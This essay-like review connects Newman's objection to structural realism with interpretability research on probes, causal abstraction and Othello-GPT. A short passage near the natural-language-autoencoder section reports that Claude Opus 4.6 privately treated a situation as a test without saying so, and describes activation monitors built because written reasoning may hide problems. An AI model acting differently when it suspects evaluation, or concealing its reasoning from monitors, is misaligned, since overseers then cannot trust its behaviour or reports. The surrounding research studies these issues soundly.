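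The defender must therefore exclude relations that are real but trivial, and keep only the important ones. Russell had made a similar distinction in geometry, where a point can be interpreted as a set of numbers or as a place in physical space, and he called the physical interpretation the important one. He could tell the two interpretations apart because only one involves our percepts. Newman saw no such test for relations among unperceived events, since all we know about those relations is which events they connect. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which he considered absurd.

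Newman added that even if important relations did form a definite class, we would need evidence that some structures are not produced by any relation in that class. Otherwise the claim would still exclude nothing. He thought our experience of familiar objects suggests there are no such structures, because these objects stand in so many relations.

Newman concluded that we must directly understand at least one relation among unperceived events. He suggested "causal proximity", which holds when two events happen near each other, overlap or something similar. We could then learn from physics the structure of the world with respect to that relation. Newman thought this proposal had difficulties. We learn what proximity is from pairs of percepts, and we would have to stretch the concept to apply it inside atoms. And if we can know one non-structural thing about the unperceived world, it is unclear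 why we could not know others.

### Russell's reply

Newman sent Russell the article, and Russell answered on 24 April 1928. He agreed that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and said he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. But he said he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space and time, and that a percept could be "co-punctual" with an unperceived event. In his book, five events are co-punctual when some region is common to all of them. Russell thought this relation could also hold between percepts, and that we could perceive it there.

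This is essentially Newman's own remedy, a given relation between what we perceive and what we don't. Russell admitted he had not yet worked out how far it would protect him, or how much it would weaken his wider view.

The wording of Russell's letter is disputed. After agreeing that a bare structural claim is only about the number of things, Russell remarked in brackets that such a claim is less trivial than it seems if the number is finite. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that he meant "not finite". In a well-ordering, every non-empty group has an earliest member. The number of members determines the structure of a finite well-ordering, so any two queues of five people have the same structure, but it does not determine the structure of an infinite one. For example, one can put the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in their usual order, or move 0 to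 the end, after all the others. Only the second order has a last member. Russell's construction of points in space-time relied on well-ordering events, and Landini thinks he had this in mind.

The typescript is evidence against a missing word, because Russell corrected it by hand in other places and left "finite" as it was. Landini acknowledges this and suggests that the sentence can be read his way even without the change. A simpler reading is that Russell thought it would be interesting to learn that the world contains only finitely many events. In any case, the proposed correction would not answer Newman's objection. An infinite collection that can be put in one of the two orders can also be put in the other, so it remains trivial to say that some relation orders it in one of these ways.

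Landini also argues that the objection did not change Russell's mind. He thinks Russell needed only to add that each percept is correlated with its causes, which is knowledge about the physical world but not about what its events are like or how they are related to each other. This seems too weak to answer Newman. Suppose we know which stimulus causes which sound. We can define a relation that holds between two stimuli whenever the first causes the lower note. The stimuli then form a series that corresponds to pitch, but only because we defined the relation that way. Correlation alone therefore does not answer Newman's argument, but co-punctuality could if we understand what it means for unperceived events to be co-punctual.

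### Carnap's founded relations

Carnap discovered the same problem independently, in sections 153 to 155 of the *Aufbau*. He had claimed that every scientific statement can in principle be a statement about structure alone, but his system still used a non-logical term, remembered similarity (Er). So he tried to define Er in purely logical terms.

According to the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* supplement, Carnap first chooses a sufficiently advanced empirical theorem about Er, written Th[Er], such as the theorem that colours form a three-dimensional space. He then replaces Er with a variable and tries to define Er as the relation R for which Th[R] is true.

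But many relations satisfy Th. Suppose there are only three experiences, with 1 remembered as similar to 2, and 2 as similar to 3. If we swap 1 and 3, we get a relation that runs from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1. It has the same pattern, so no structural theorem can be true of one relation and false of the other, yet the new relation has the memories backwards. Carnap saw that rearranging the experiences can always produce such relations.

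His solution was to consider only *founded* relations, by which he meant natural relations that we can experience. The pairs that belong to a founded relation have something in common that a person can notice. The definition then becomes:

Er = the relation R such that R is founded and Th[R].

If exactly one founded relation satisfies the theorem, restricting the choice to founded relations picks out the right one. But "founded" is a new undefined term, and the system is purely structural only if that term belongs to logic. Carnap's brief argument was that foundedness does not belong to any particular subject and that every system of the kind he was considering would need it, so it is "perhaps permissible" to count it as a basic concept of logic.

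Few philosophers have accepted the argument. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, point out that being general is not enough to make "founded" a logical concept, because "object" is just as general and arguably isn't one either. The more serious difficulty is that "founded" fails a test later proposed by the logician Alfred Tarski, under which a notion is logical only if it is unaffected by every rearrangement of the things one is talking about. Rearranging the experiences turns Er, which is founded, into relations that are not. The term has to fail this test to be useful to Carnap, because if foundedness survived every rearrangement, the backwards relation would be founded too and his definition would again fit more than one relation.

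MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, nevertheless defends Carnap's claim that foundedness is logical. The philosophers David Lewis and Phillip Bricker discussed one idea in its favour in their letters, that one cannot describe anything determinately without relying on natural properties. That would make naturalness universal, as logic is supposed to be. But a distinction can be a fact about the world even if every description depends on it, and this distinction plainly has to be such a fact.

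Chalmers distinguishes pure structuralism, which describes the world in logical terms only, from weak structuralism, which also keeps a few relations whose meaning we already understand. In *From the Aufbau*, he describes Carnap as a weak structuralist who wanted to be a pure one. Newman's theorem refutes pure structuralism. It does not refute most of Carnap's book, because remembered similarity keeps its meaning there and definitions, such as the one for sight, describe the structure of a given relation.

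### Theories with "there is" in place of their terms

The modern debate usually concerns Ramsey sentences, like the one Leitgeb used to repair Carnap's placing of colours in space. The Ramsey sentence of a whole theory keeps the terms for what we can observe and replaces every term for an unobservable property or relation, such as "electron", with a variable introduced by "there is something such that".

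Some structural realists, including John Worrall and Elie Zahar, proposed that the Ramsey sentence expresses a theory's structural content. It has the same observable consequences as the theory, and it seems to describe how unobservable things are arranged but not what they are like. In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman objected that Newman's argument applies to it directly. They argued that the Ramsey sentence is guaranteed to be true if the theory is consistent, everything it implies about observable things is true, and the world contains the right number of things. They concluded that the proposal would turn physics into "mere mathematical truths".

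Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, gives an example. A realist might hold that moments of time, ordered by "before", have the same structure as the real numbers ordered by size. If we treat both "moment" and "before" as theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence is that some set of things, ordered by some relation, has this structure. This is true if the world contains as many things as there are real numbers, even if none of them has anything to do with time.

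Ketland also corrected the claim that Demopoulos and Friedman had made. His theorem applies to theories that distinguish observable relations, theoretical relations and mixed ones, which connect observable things to unobservable things. The Ramsey sentence of such a theory is true if and only if the theory has a model, meaning a structure that satisfies everything in the theory, with two features:

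- its observable part is isomorphic to the actual observable things and their relations;
- its theoretical part has as many members as there are actual unobservable things.

The proof uses Newman's method twice, once to match the observable part of the model to the observable world and once to match the theoretical part to the unobservable things. Carrying the model's theoretical and mixed relations across these matchings produces relations in the world that satisfy the theory.

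So it is not quite enough that all the theory's observable consequences are true. Ketland (2013), in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, mentions a simple kind of counterexample from a 1978 paper by Johan van Benthem, in which the natural numbers serve as the observable things. For instance, suppose a theory says that 0 lacks some hidden property, that a number has it exactly when the next number does, and that something has it. No property of the natural numbers can meet these conditions, because if 0 lacks it, so does 1, then 2, and so on. Yet the theory has no false consequences about 0 and "the next number" that can be stated in ordinary first-order logic, which can generalise about numbers but not about sets of them. First-order logic cannot rule out extra numbers that can't be reached by counting up from 0, and those could have the property.

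The correction matters to logicians but does little to help structural realists. As Ketland explains in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), their position becomes almost the same as constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what we can observe. Structural realism adds only a claim about how many unobservable things there are. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, Ketland adds that any claim that something represents a structure also seems to be a Ramsey sentence, in which case the objection applies well beyond physics.

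### Putnam's argument about reference

In 1977, Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory could be false. He considered a theory that is consistent and passes every test anyone could make. Because it is consistent, it has a model. If the world has as many objects as the model, we can match the two one to one and let each word of the theory refer to the things in the world that are matched with what it refers to in the model. Every sentence of the theory is then true. Objecting that we meant the words differently doesn't help, since the theory already passes every test that could show what we meant.

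Newman asked what a structural claim tells us about the world. Putnam asked how our words come to refer to one relation rather than another with the same structure, which puts in doubt even what the phrase "given relation" refers to. Landini regards the two debates as largely separate, partly because Putnam relied on a result about first-order theories and Russell's logic was stronger. But Putnam's argument uses that result only to find a model of a suitable size. Both arguments match two sets of objects one to one and carry the relations across from one set to the other, and Ketland's proof shows that this step works for stronger logics too.

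G. H. Merrill replied to Putnam in 1980 that most of the sets produced by such a matching do not correspond to any physical property, so our words cannot refer to them. Putnam answered that which properties count as physical depends only on what our physical theory contains, and that theory is open to reinterpretation like everything else. Landini calls this a stalemate. Merrill's reply works only if the distinction between physical properties and arbitrary sets exists independently of our theories.

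### Natural properties

Lewis accepted that. He held that some properties and relations are natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other and owe their causal powers to them. Others are arbitrary groupings, like Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. As MacBride explains, Lewis thought that a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions leading to it from perfectly natural ones. Newman's relation "has a name from a different alphabet" would therefore rank very low in naturalness, although it is not a mere list.

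Lewis used naturalness to answer Putnam. He argued that a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit our use of it, and that this is a fact about the world, not another sentence in the theory. The same idea turns a structural claim into "there is a *natural* relation with this pattern". Chalmers, in *Carnap's Second Aufbau and David Lewis's Aufbau*, argues that Carnap could have described the whole physical world this way. Such a description can be false, because there may be no natural relation with that pattern.

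This reply treats as basic a distinction that Newman thought it absurd to treat as basic. Lewis defended the distinction as part of common sense and said he needed it anyway to explain laws, causes and the contents of thoughts. Goodman thought that to call a property natural is only to say that we are used to it. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, mentions two other worries from the literature: our list of natural kinds may change as science advances, and we may need non-structural language to say which kinds are natural. Newman's request for evidence still applies too, because the reply works only if natural relations are scarce enough that many patterns have no natural relation matching them.

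Lewis pointed out a drawback in "Ramseyan Humility". If two natural properties exchanged their places in the pattern, the description would still be true. We can learn from it that some natural property does what mass does, but not which one. Chalmers thinks Carnap would not have minded, since Carnap had no interest in differences that nobody can express. Chalmers considers naturalness a structural notion in a broad sense, because it belongs to an objective description of the world, but he doesn't claim that it belongs to logic. He thinks everyone needs some non-logical notion to escape Newman's problem.

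### Relations we already understand

Weak structuralism keeps particular relations, so it doesn't need a general theory of naturalness. Russell kept co-punctuality, and Newman kept causal proximity. In a passage that Bueno and Meier quote from his 2012 book *Constructing the World*, Chalmers suggests that one might be able to work out all truths from truths stated in logical terms and a limited vocabulary of basic relations. Newman's problem refutes the claim that logical terms alone are enough, but it doesn't settle whether they are enough when combined with basic relations.

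The difficulty is to explain how we understand a relation where we have never observed it. The philosopher Holger Lyre, whose proposal Kleiner discusses, follows Russell in relying on space and time. Lyre argues that the sense organs encode spatial changes and differences in time that exist outside us, so some relations carry over from the world to the brain. This is plausible for the relations our senses respond to, but it is less clear that it extends to whatever happens inside a proton.

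Keeping one relation also leaves the others open to Newman's objection. Suppose we know what "next to" means but say of every other relation only that it exists and has a certain pattern. We can then make informative claims about how things are placed. But if we add that "there is also a relation with pattern W, which holds only between neighbours", we learn only that there are enough neighbours, suitably arranged, for such a relation to exist. This is still a claim about "next to" and gives us no information about any second relation.

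Ketland's theorem depends on how many terms one replaces in this way. He replaced the mixed relations as well as the purely theoretical ones, remarking that he had seen no explicit discussion of whether to do so. A structural realist could refuse to replace the mixed relations, because "larger than" and "part of" apply to both tables and molecules, and if we understand them for tables, we may already understand them for molecules. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi questioned the replacement of mixed relations in 2006. Keeping more of these terms allows the resulting sentence to describe unobservable things more fully, but makes it less a claim about structure alone.

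### Laws and causes

Melia and Saatsi also proposed to strengthen Ramsey sentences with terms such as "it is a law that". A scientific theory implies that two quantities go together and would still do so if circumstances changed. Newman's method produces a relation with the right pattern among the things that actually exist, but we have no reason to expect the relation to keep this pattern in other circumstances. In the society of four people, acquaintance depends on who has met whom, so A and B would not be acquainted if they had never met. Ring 2 is a list, so it would stay the same regardless of who had met.

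This reply describes something scientists care about, but it succeeds only if "law" or "cause" has a meaning of its own. If a relation is instead any assignment of pairs of things to each possible situation, Newman's method works again, because we can match things separately in every situation and choose whichever pairs make the claim true. We would then learn from the strengthened claim what would be observed in other circumstances, which is not trivial, but we would learn nothing about unobserved things except how many there would be. To exclude such assignments, we must already distinguish genuine dependence from a list of what happens in each case. Empiricists such as van Fraassen are suspicious of that distinction.

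### Founded relations without the logic

Bueno and Meier return to Carnap's founded relations but treat them as empirical. In their view, nobody who uses a scientific theory works with a bare structure, because using the theory includes saying which system it is about. Their example is a theory of collisions with a finite set of bodies, two moments (before and after the collision), a function that gives each body's velocity at each moment, and another that gives its mass. Many collections of things would fit this description if it were read as pure mathematics. Once we say that the members of the set are particles and that the functions are velocity and mass, whether a given system fits is no longer trivial.

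Bueno and Meier also reject the assumption that a relation is just a set of pairs. "Taller than" and "neither shorter than nor the same height as" apply to the same pairs of people, but they arguably express different relations. Founded relations must be ones we can experience, and Bueno and Meier leave open how broadly to understand experience. A strict empiricist may include only what the naked eye can observe, another empiricist may add what we see through reliable instruments, and a realist may include anything we can detect.

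They admit that this means giving up pure structuralism, which they think made little sense anyway. Their account is convincing as a description of scientific practice, since scientists do fix their relations by measuring things and find out afterwards what structure those relations have. But they assume that "particle" and "mass" already have definite meanings, which is what Putnam questioned. Their account also helps least with relations that nobody can experience even indirectly, where Russell most needed help, because a strict empiricist must do without such relations.

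### Changing what a structural claim means

Kleiner tries to solve the problem by changing the conditions under which a structural claim is true. The problem is urgent in consciousness science, where researchers describe experiences with mathematical spaces. For example, integrated information theory calculates a complex structure for any physical system and identifies it with the system's experience, but does not interpret the structure in terms of what the experience is like. Kleiner argues that, on the usual understanding of structural claims, this identification would establish only how many elements the experience has.

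On the usual understanding, the elements of a structure must be real properties of the world or of an experience, and the relation between them must exist. Newman's theorem guarantees the second condition, so Kleiner adds that some real property must correspond to the relation. This property must connect the same number of elements as the relation does. Because very different relations can connect pairs, it must also behave like the relation when things change.

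Suppose the relation is similarity between colours, and a person sees two similar shades of red. The corresponding property is the similarity the person experiences. It should remain if the shades change into two similar blues, because the relation still holds, and disappear if they change into red and green. A relation made up by listing pairs will normally have no such property. Kleiner extends the idea beyond experience by considering changes between situations that the laws of nature allow. Experimenters could study these changes by varying conditions in a small part of the world.

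Kleiner presents this as a challenge to Chalmers's view that we always need something beyond logic. But the new condition itself goes beyond logic, because it depends on real properties and on which changes are possible. The proposal is better seen as a more exact version of the replies that rely on natural properties or laws, and it makes it clearer what to test.

The method is also limited when a structure has no symmetries. It recognises a relation by the changes that preserve it, and the only change that preserves such a structure is the one that leaves everything as it is. Kleiner proves that no property can then correspond to the relation in the required way if the relation holds in at least two cases. He suggests that better mathematics might remove this limit, or that we should accept it because a structure is meaningful only to the extent that we can investigate it by varying things.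 Accepting it would exclude a railway network in which every station has a unique place, even though Carnap could identify every station in such a network from an unlabelled map.

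## Can any structure be read into any neural network?

Newman's argument works because one can define a relation after seeing what pattern it must have. Interpretability researchers have the same freedom if they may use any map from activations to the world. Li and colleagues explain why a match would then mean little. One can call the output of any function g of the activations the "world model", and define the matching description of the world as whatever one gets by observing the world, running the network on the observation and applying g. The two agree by definition, so we learn only that the input contained enough information to compute the description and that the network had not destroyed it.

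### A linear probe that fits any map

Allowing only weighted sums does not prevent this. Suppose a language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and researchers collect one activation for each of 4,000 places. They want a linear probe that gives each place's latitude. The probe has 4,096 weights and a constant, so they can adjust 4,097 numbers to satisfy 4,000 equations, one for each place:

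w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ,

where xᵢ is the activation for place i and yᵢ is its latitude. Suppose also that the activations are in general position, which here means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. The equations then have a solution whatever the numbers yᵢ are. The probe can fit the true latitudes perfectly, but it can also fit the latitudes after someone has shuffled them among the places, or 4,000 lottery numbers. A second probe can do the same for longitude, so in this sense the activations contain the real map and every scrambled version of it.

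A perfect fit on these 4,000 places is therefore no evidence of a map. With 97 more unknowns than equations, infinitely many probes fit those places, and they disagree about new ones. Accurate predictions for new places are evidence, because the researchers fix the weights before they look at those places. If a probe trained on true latitudes also gets unfamiliar cities right, the activations must vary with latitude in some regular way. A probe trained on shuffled latitudes will do no better on new places than guessing, because shuffling removes any regular relation between the activations and the latitudes.

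More data reduces the problem only gradually. With 40,000 places, a linear probe can no longer fit arbitrary numbers exactly, but it will still explain about a tenth of the variance in shuffled latitudes on its training set, because it has about a tenth as many weights as there are places.

### Random labels and untrained networks

New examples are a good test only if they are new in the right respect. Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also invented a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in every sentence. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, they reasoned that a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

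The accuracies below, in per cent, are for sentences that the probes had not seen in training.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Most words in the test sentences had also appeared in training, so the probe could succeed by memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Considering selectivity can change which layer seems to represent grammar better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against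 26.0).

Researchers have since adapted the method to other shortcuts. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly shuffled the correct answers for its geographical probes ten times and measured how much smaller the error was with the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. Activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a step's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they must pick up something besides position.

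However, selectivity does not depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method based on prompting the language model reached 74 per cent on random labels. This made it look like the least selective method tested, but comparisons with random models suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. High selectivity also does not show that the activations "genuinely" encode a property, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, because the property might be just as easy to read from the raw input.

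Researchers can test what training contributed by applying the same probe to a network with the same design but random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs, ignoring rounding. A list of Othello moves can therefore be recovered from such a network's activations, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them. If a simple probe succeeds on the trained network and fails on the untrained one, training has made the board easier to read.

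### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

Interventions test what the network does with an activation, so they might seem to avoid these problems. Under causal abstraction, a general theory of such tests, a network carries out an algorithm if interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects under some translation between their states.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

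When both pairs in an input match, the algorithm answers "yes". If B₁ is then replaced with its value from a second input, in which the first pair doesn't match, the answer changes to "no". To test a network, researchers run it on both inputs, copy the part of the activation that is supposed to correspond to B₁ from the second run into the first, and check whether the network's answer also changes to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

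In a network built by hand, it can be obvious which part corresponds to B₁. Geiger and colleagues describe one in which two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two symbols, written as numbers. The two units have equal values exactly when the symbols match. Trained networks usually spread such information over many units, so researchers apply an invertible function to the whole activation, swap some of the new coordinates and then apply the inverse. In a network trained on the matching task, Geiger and other colleagues had found no set of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal them.

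A more flexible translation can find variables that the system never computes separately. In one possible circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in this circuit compares the second pair on its own. But that pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so we can translate D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂. Setting B₁ to "match" then means fixing D₁ at "match" and replacing D₂'s rule with one that compares only the second pair. If we allow this elaborate operation, the circuit counts as carrying out the original algorithm.

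### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the translation may be any invertible function at each layer, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, given some mild conditions. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
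3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to match each variable of the algorithm with its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the translation layer by layer. Different inputs have different activations, so an activation identifies its input and therefore the value of each of the algorithm's variables for that input. The translation puts the value of the variable on one coordinate and the remaining information on the others. Swapping in a different value may give a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The translation can match that combination with any unused activation, so we choose one from which the rest of the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption ensures that such an activation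 exists.

This is Newman's construction with interventions added. He transferred a relation through a one-to-one matching, and here we transfer an algorithm's pattern of causes and effects. As in his case, the unrestricted claim still has a little content, since it implies that the network gets the answers right, gives different inputs different internal states and has enough units.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with arguments by Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 against simple accounts of how physical systems carry out computations. Those accounts required only that the system's successive states map to those of the computation. Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The theorem is stronger than the older arguments because causal abstraction already includes such a requirement.

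### Perfect scores for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one can find such translations in practice. They compared three kinds: leaving the units as they are, linear maps that preserve distances, and non-linear maps computed by an invertible neural network. On the matching task, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complex map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network.

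Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on inputs such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They looked for the algorithm's one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. With the non-linear map, they found a perfect match in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, and after training they matched the algorithm less well than before.

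A measure on which random networks do better than trained ones can't be used to determine what training has produced. The theorem cannot explain these results, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. The translation itself is probably solving the task. Each swap passes through the translation, which can learn to turn the altered coordinates into an activation that happens to give the right output.

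The perfect scores came from new test sentences, but with names that also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. They regard the theorem's translation as an extreme form of overfitting, since it exists but is not guaranteed to be learnable from limited data or to work on new inputs. A translation was also hard to find for an algorithm that just copies the first symbol before computing the answer, where accuracy stayed around 50 per cent even with the non-linear map.

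The dilemma in their title is that linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find almost any structure. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Many explanations can fit a network even when the maps are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations.

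They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute the function when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the unit's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's variables under interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

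Each of these maps assigns ranges of a few units' activations to 0 or 1, which makes it simpler than the elaborate functions in the theorem. Limiting complexity therefore doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, because it is hard to see why one extra unit should rule out an entirely different algorithm.

However, the task has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has to match very few cases. When the researchers trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

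Having many explanations that fit a network is less of a problem than having every explanation fit, and for some of the small networks the search found no valid explanation. Several explanations may work equally well for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but they are a problem for a researcher who wants to say that the network computes OR in one particular unit.

### Which maps should count?

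Most interpretability research allows only linear maps. This may reflect a preference for simple mathematics, but the way networks compute also supports it. The next layer begins by computing weighted sums, so it can readily use a property that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar argument from neuroscience. To the extent that this argument is right, linearity is part of the system under study, as acquaintance was in Newman's society of four.

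But layers also apply non-linear functions, and some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. They knew of no such encoding for a variable with a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear maps because the accuracy of these maps rose with the Pythia model's own performance, but they could not justify this preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may partly learn the task. For now, linearity is a reasonable hypothesis about networks, and one that researchers find convenient.

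Another restriction is to choose the map itself in advance. Li and colleagues' definition fixes only a class of maps. In the example of the 4,000 places, that class was linear probes, and it still contained a probe for every scrambled atlas. A stricter rule would take the map from the network itself. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own units are its natural building blocks. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer of an improved image model are easy to interpret. Almost none were in an older model, which had convinced many researchers that networks tangle unrelated concepts together.

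If that working hypothesis holds up, the units would be good candidates for the given items needed to answer Newman's objection. The hypothesis would not settle what each unit stands for, since researchers usually decide that after seeing what activates it. The small "exclusive or" network also had well-defined units, but there were many consistent ways to label them.

Another map of this kind is the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts off a model's intermediate layers. It uses derivatives, which measure how small changes in an activation affect what the network computes later, and averages them over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that is still a single linear map at each layer. Because the map comes from the network's own computations, nobody fits it to a list of desired answers. But the improved version uses learned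 weights and filters out words the researchers consider spurious, which reintroduces some choice.

Geiger and colleagues would keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm but set a higher standard for explanations. On their view, even the elaborate translations give control over a network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. A good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child compares shapes and faces by computing B₁ and B₂, the same procedure should work when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. They cite evidence that, in language models, variables located with linear maps help predict behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

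This requirement comes closest to answering Newman. A translation chosen to fit one set of cases is a relation defined after seeing them, but it is already fixed before the next set is tested, so the claim that it still works can be false. A complex map can meet the requirement as well as a simple one, provided it keeps predicting correctly. But researchers still have to decide which new cases matter. New sentences with old names were too easy a test in the Pythia experiment, and new cities in familiar countries might be too easy for a probe that has learned only where each country is.

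The conditions that Li and colleagues set for world models address a different kind of triviality, in which the match is real but the network did little to produce it. Their "learned" condition excludes models that the input already contains, which rules out more than one might expect. Co-occurrence statistics already contain rough linear models of some social and geographical facts. A theorem by Floris Takens also implies that a series of partial measurements can contain the full state of a system. For a frictionless pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, five successive readings of the angle are generally enough. A network trained on such readings might appear to have discovered speed, even though the input already contained it in another form.

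The "emergent" condition does the same for the output, since a network trained to judge the sentiment of reviews would obviously contain information about sentiment. The "causal" condition excludes a model stored in part of the activation that later layers ignore. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that other researchers had trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text.

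The first two conditions depend on which functions count as simple. A property that no linear function can extract from the input may be easy for a small network to extract, so the choice of functions can change whether a world model counts as learned. The conditions are useful for measuring what the network has added relative to a chosen probe, but they provide no basis for choosing the probe.

The description of the world needs a restriction too, or researchers could invent a feature of the world to match whatever the activations contain. For worlds without an exact mathematical form, Li and colleagues suggest allowing descriptions that a person can reasonably understand. This standard partly reflects our interests, but researchers did not make up latitude to suit a network, and its values were fixed before the network existed. In a claim about latitude, the relation in the world is therefore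 already given, and researchers can choose only how to read the activations.

### Translating activations into words

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions.

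Newman's objection applies to the reconstruction score. If the first copy swapped the words "river" and "city" in everything it wrote, and the second copy read them with the same swap, the reconstructions would be just as accurate. The score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that its words have their usual meanings. Both copies start from a model that already uses English normally, which makes a code like this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

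The descriptions therefore need tests that don't rely on reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked theirs with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. In one audit, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. If such a description is right, the model should, for example, behave differently once the signs of a test are removed.

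Such checks matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason why the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved from trying to understand networks completely to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team wants monitors that inspect activations directly, because a model's written reasoning may no longer reveal a problem. When there is no written reasoning to compare with a translation of the activations, the evidence for that translation has to come from what the model does next.

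## What do models trained on board games represent?

Board games are a good test of what a network represents, because a short program can work out the true position after every move. In Othello, each move places a disc and flips the opponent's discs that it traps to the player's colour. A list of moves gives only the squares where players put discs, so to know who owns a disc now, one must also work out every flip since it was placed.

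### The first Othello experiments

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that start with discs. After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A second network, trained on about 140,000 championship games, had an error rate of 5.17 per cent.

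The first network might have memorised games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and trained another network on 20 million of the rest. Its top move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time in test games it had not seen.

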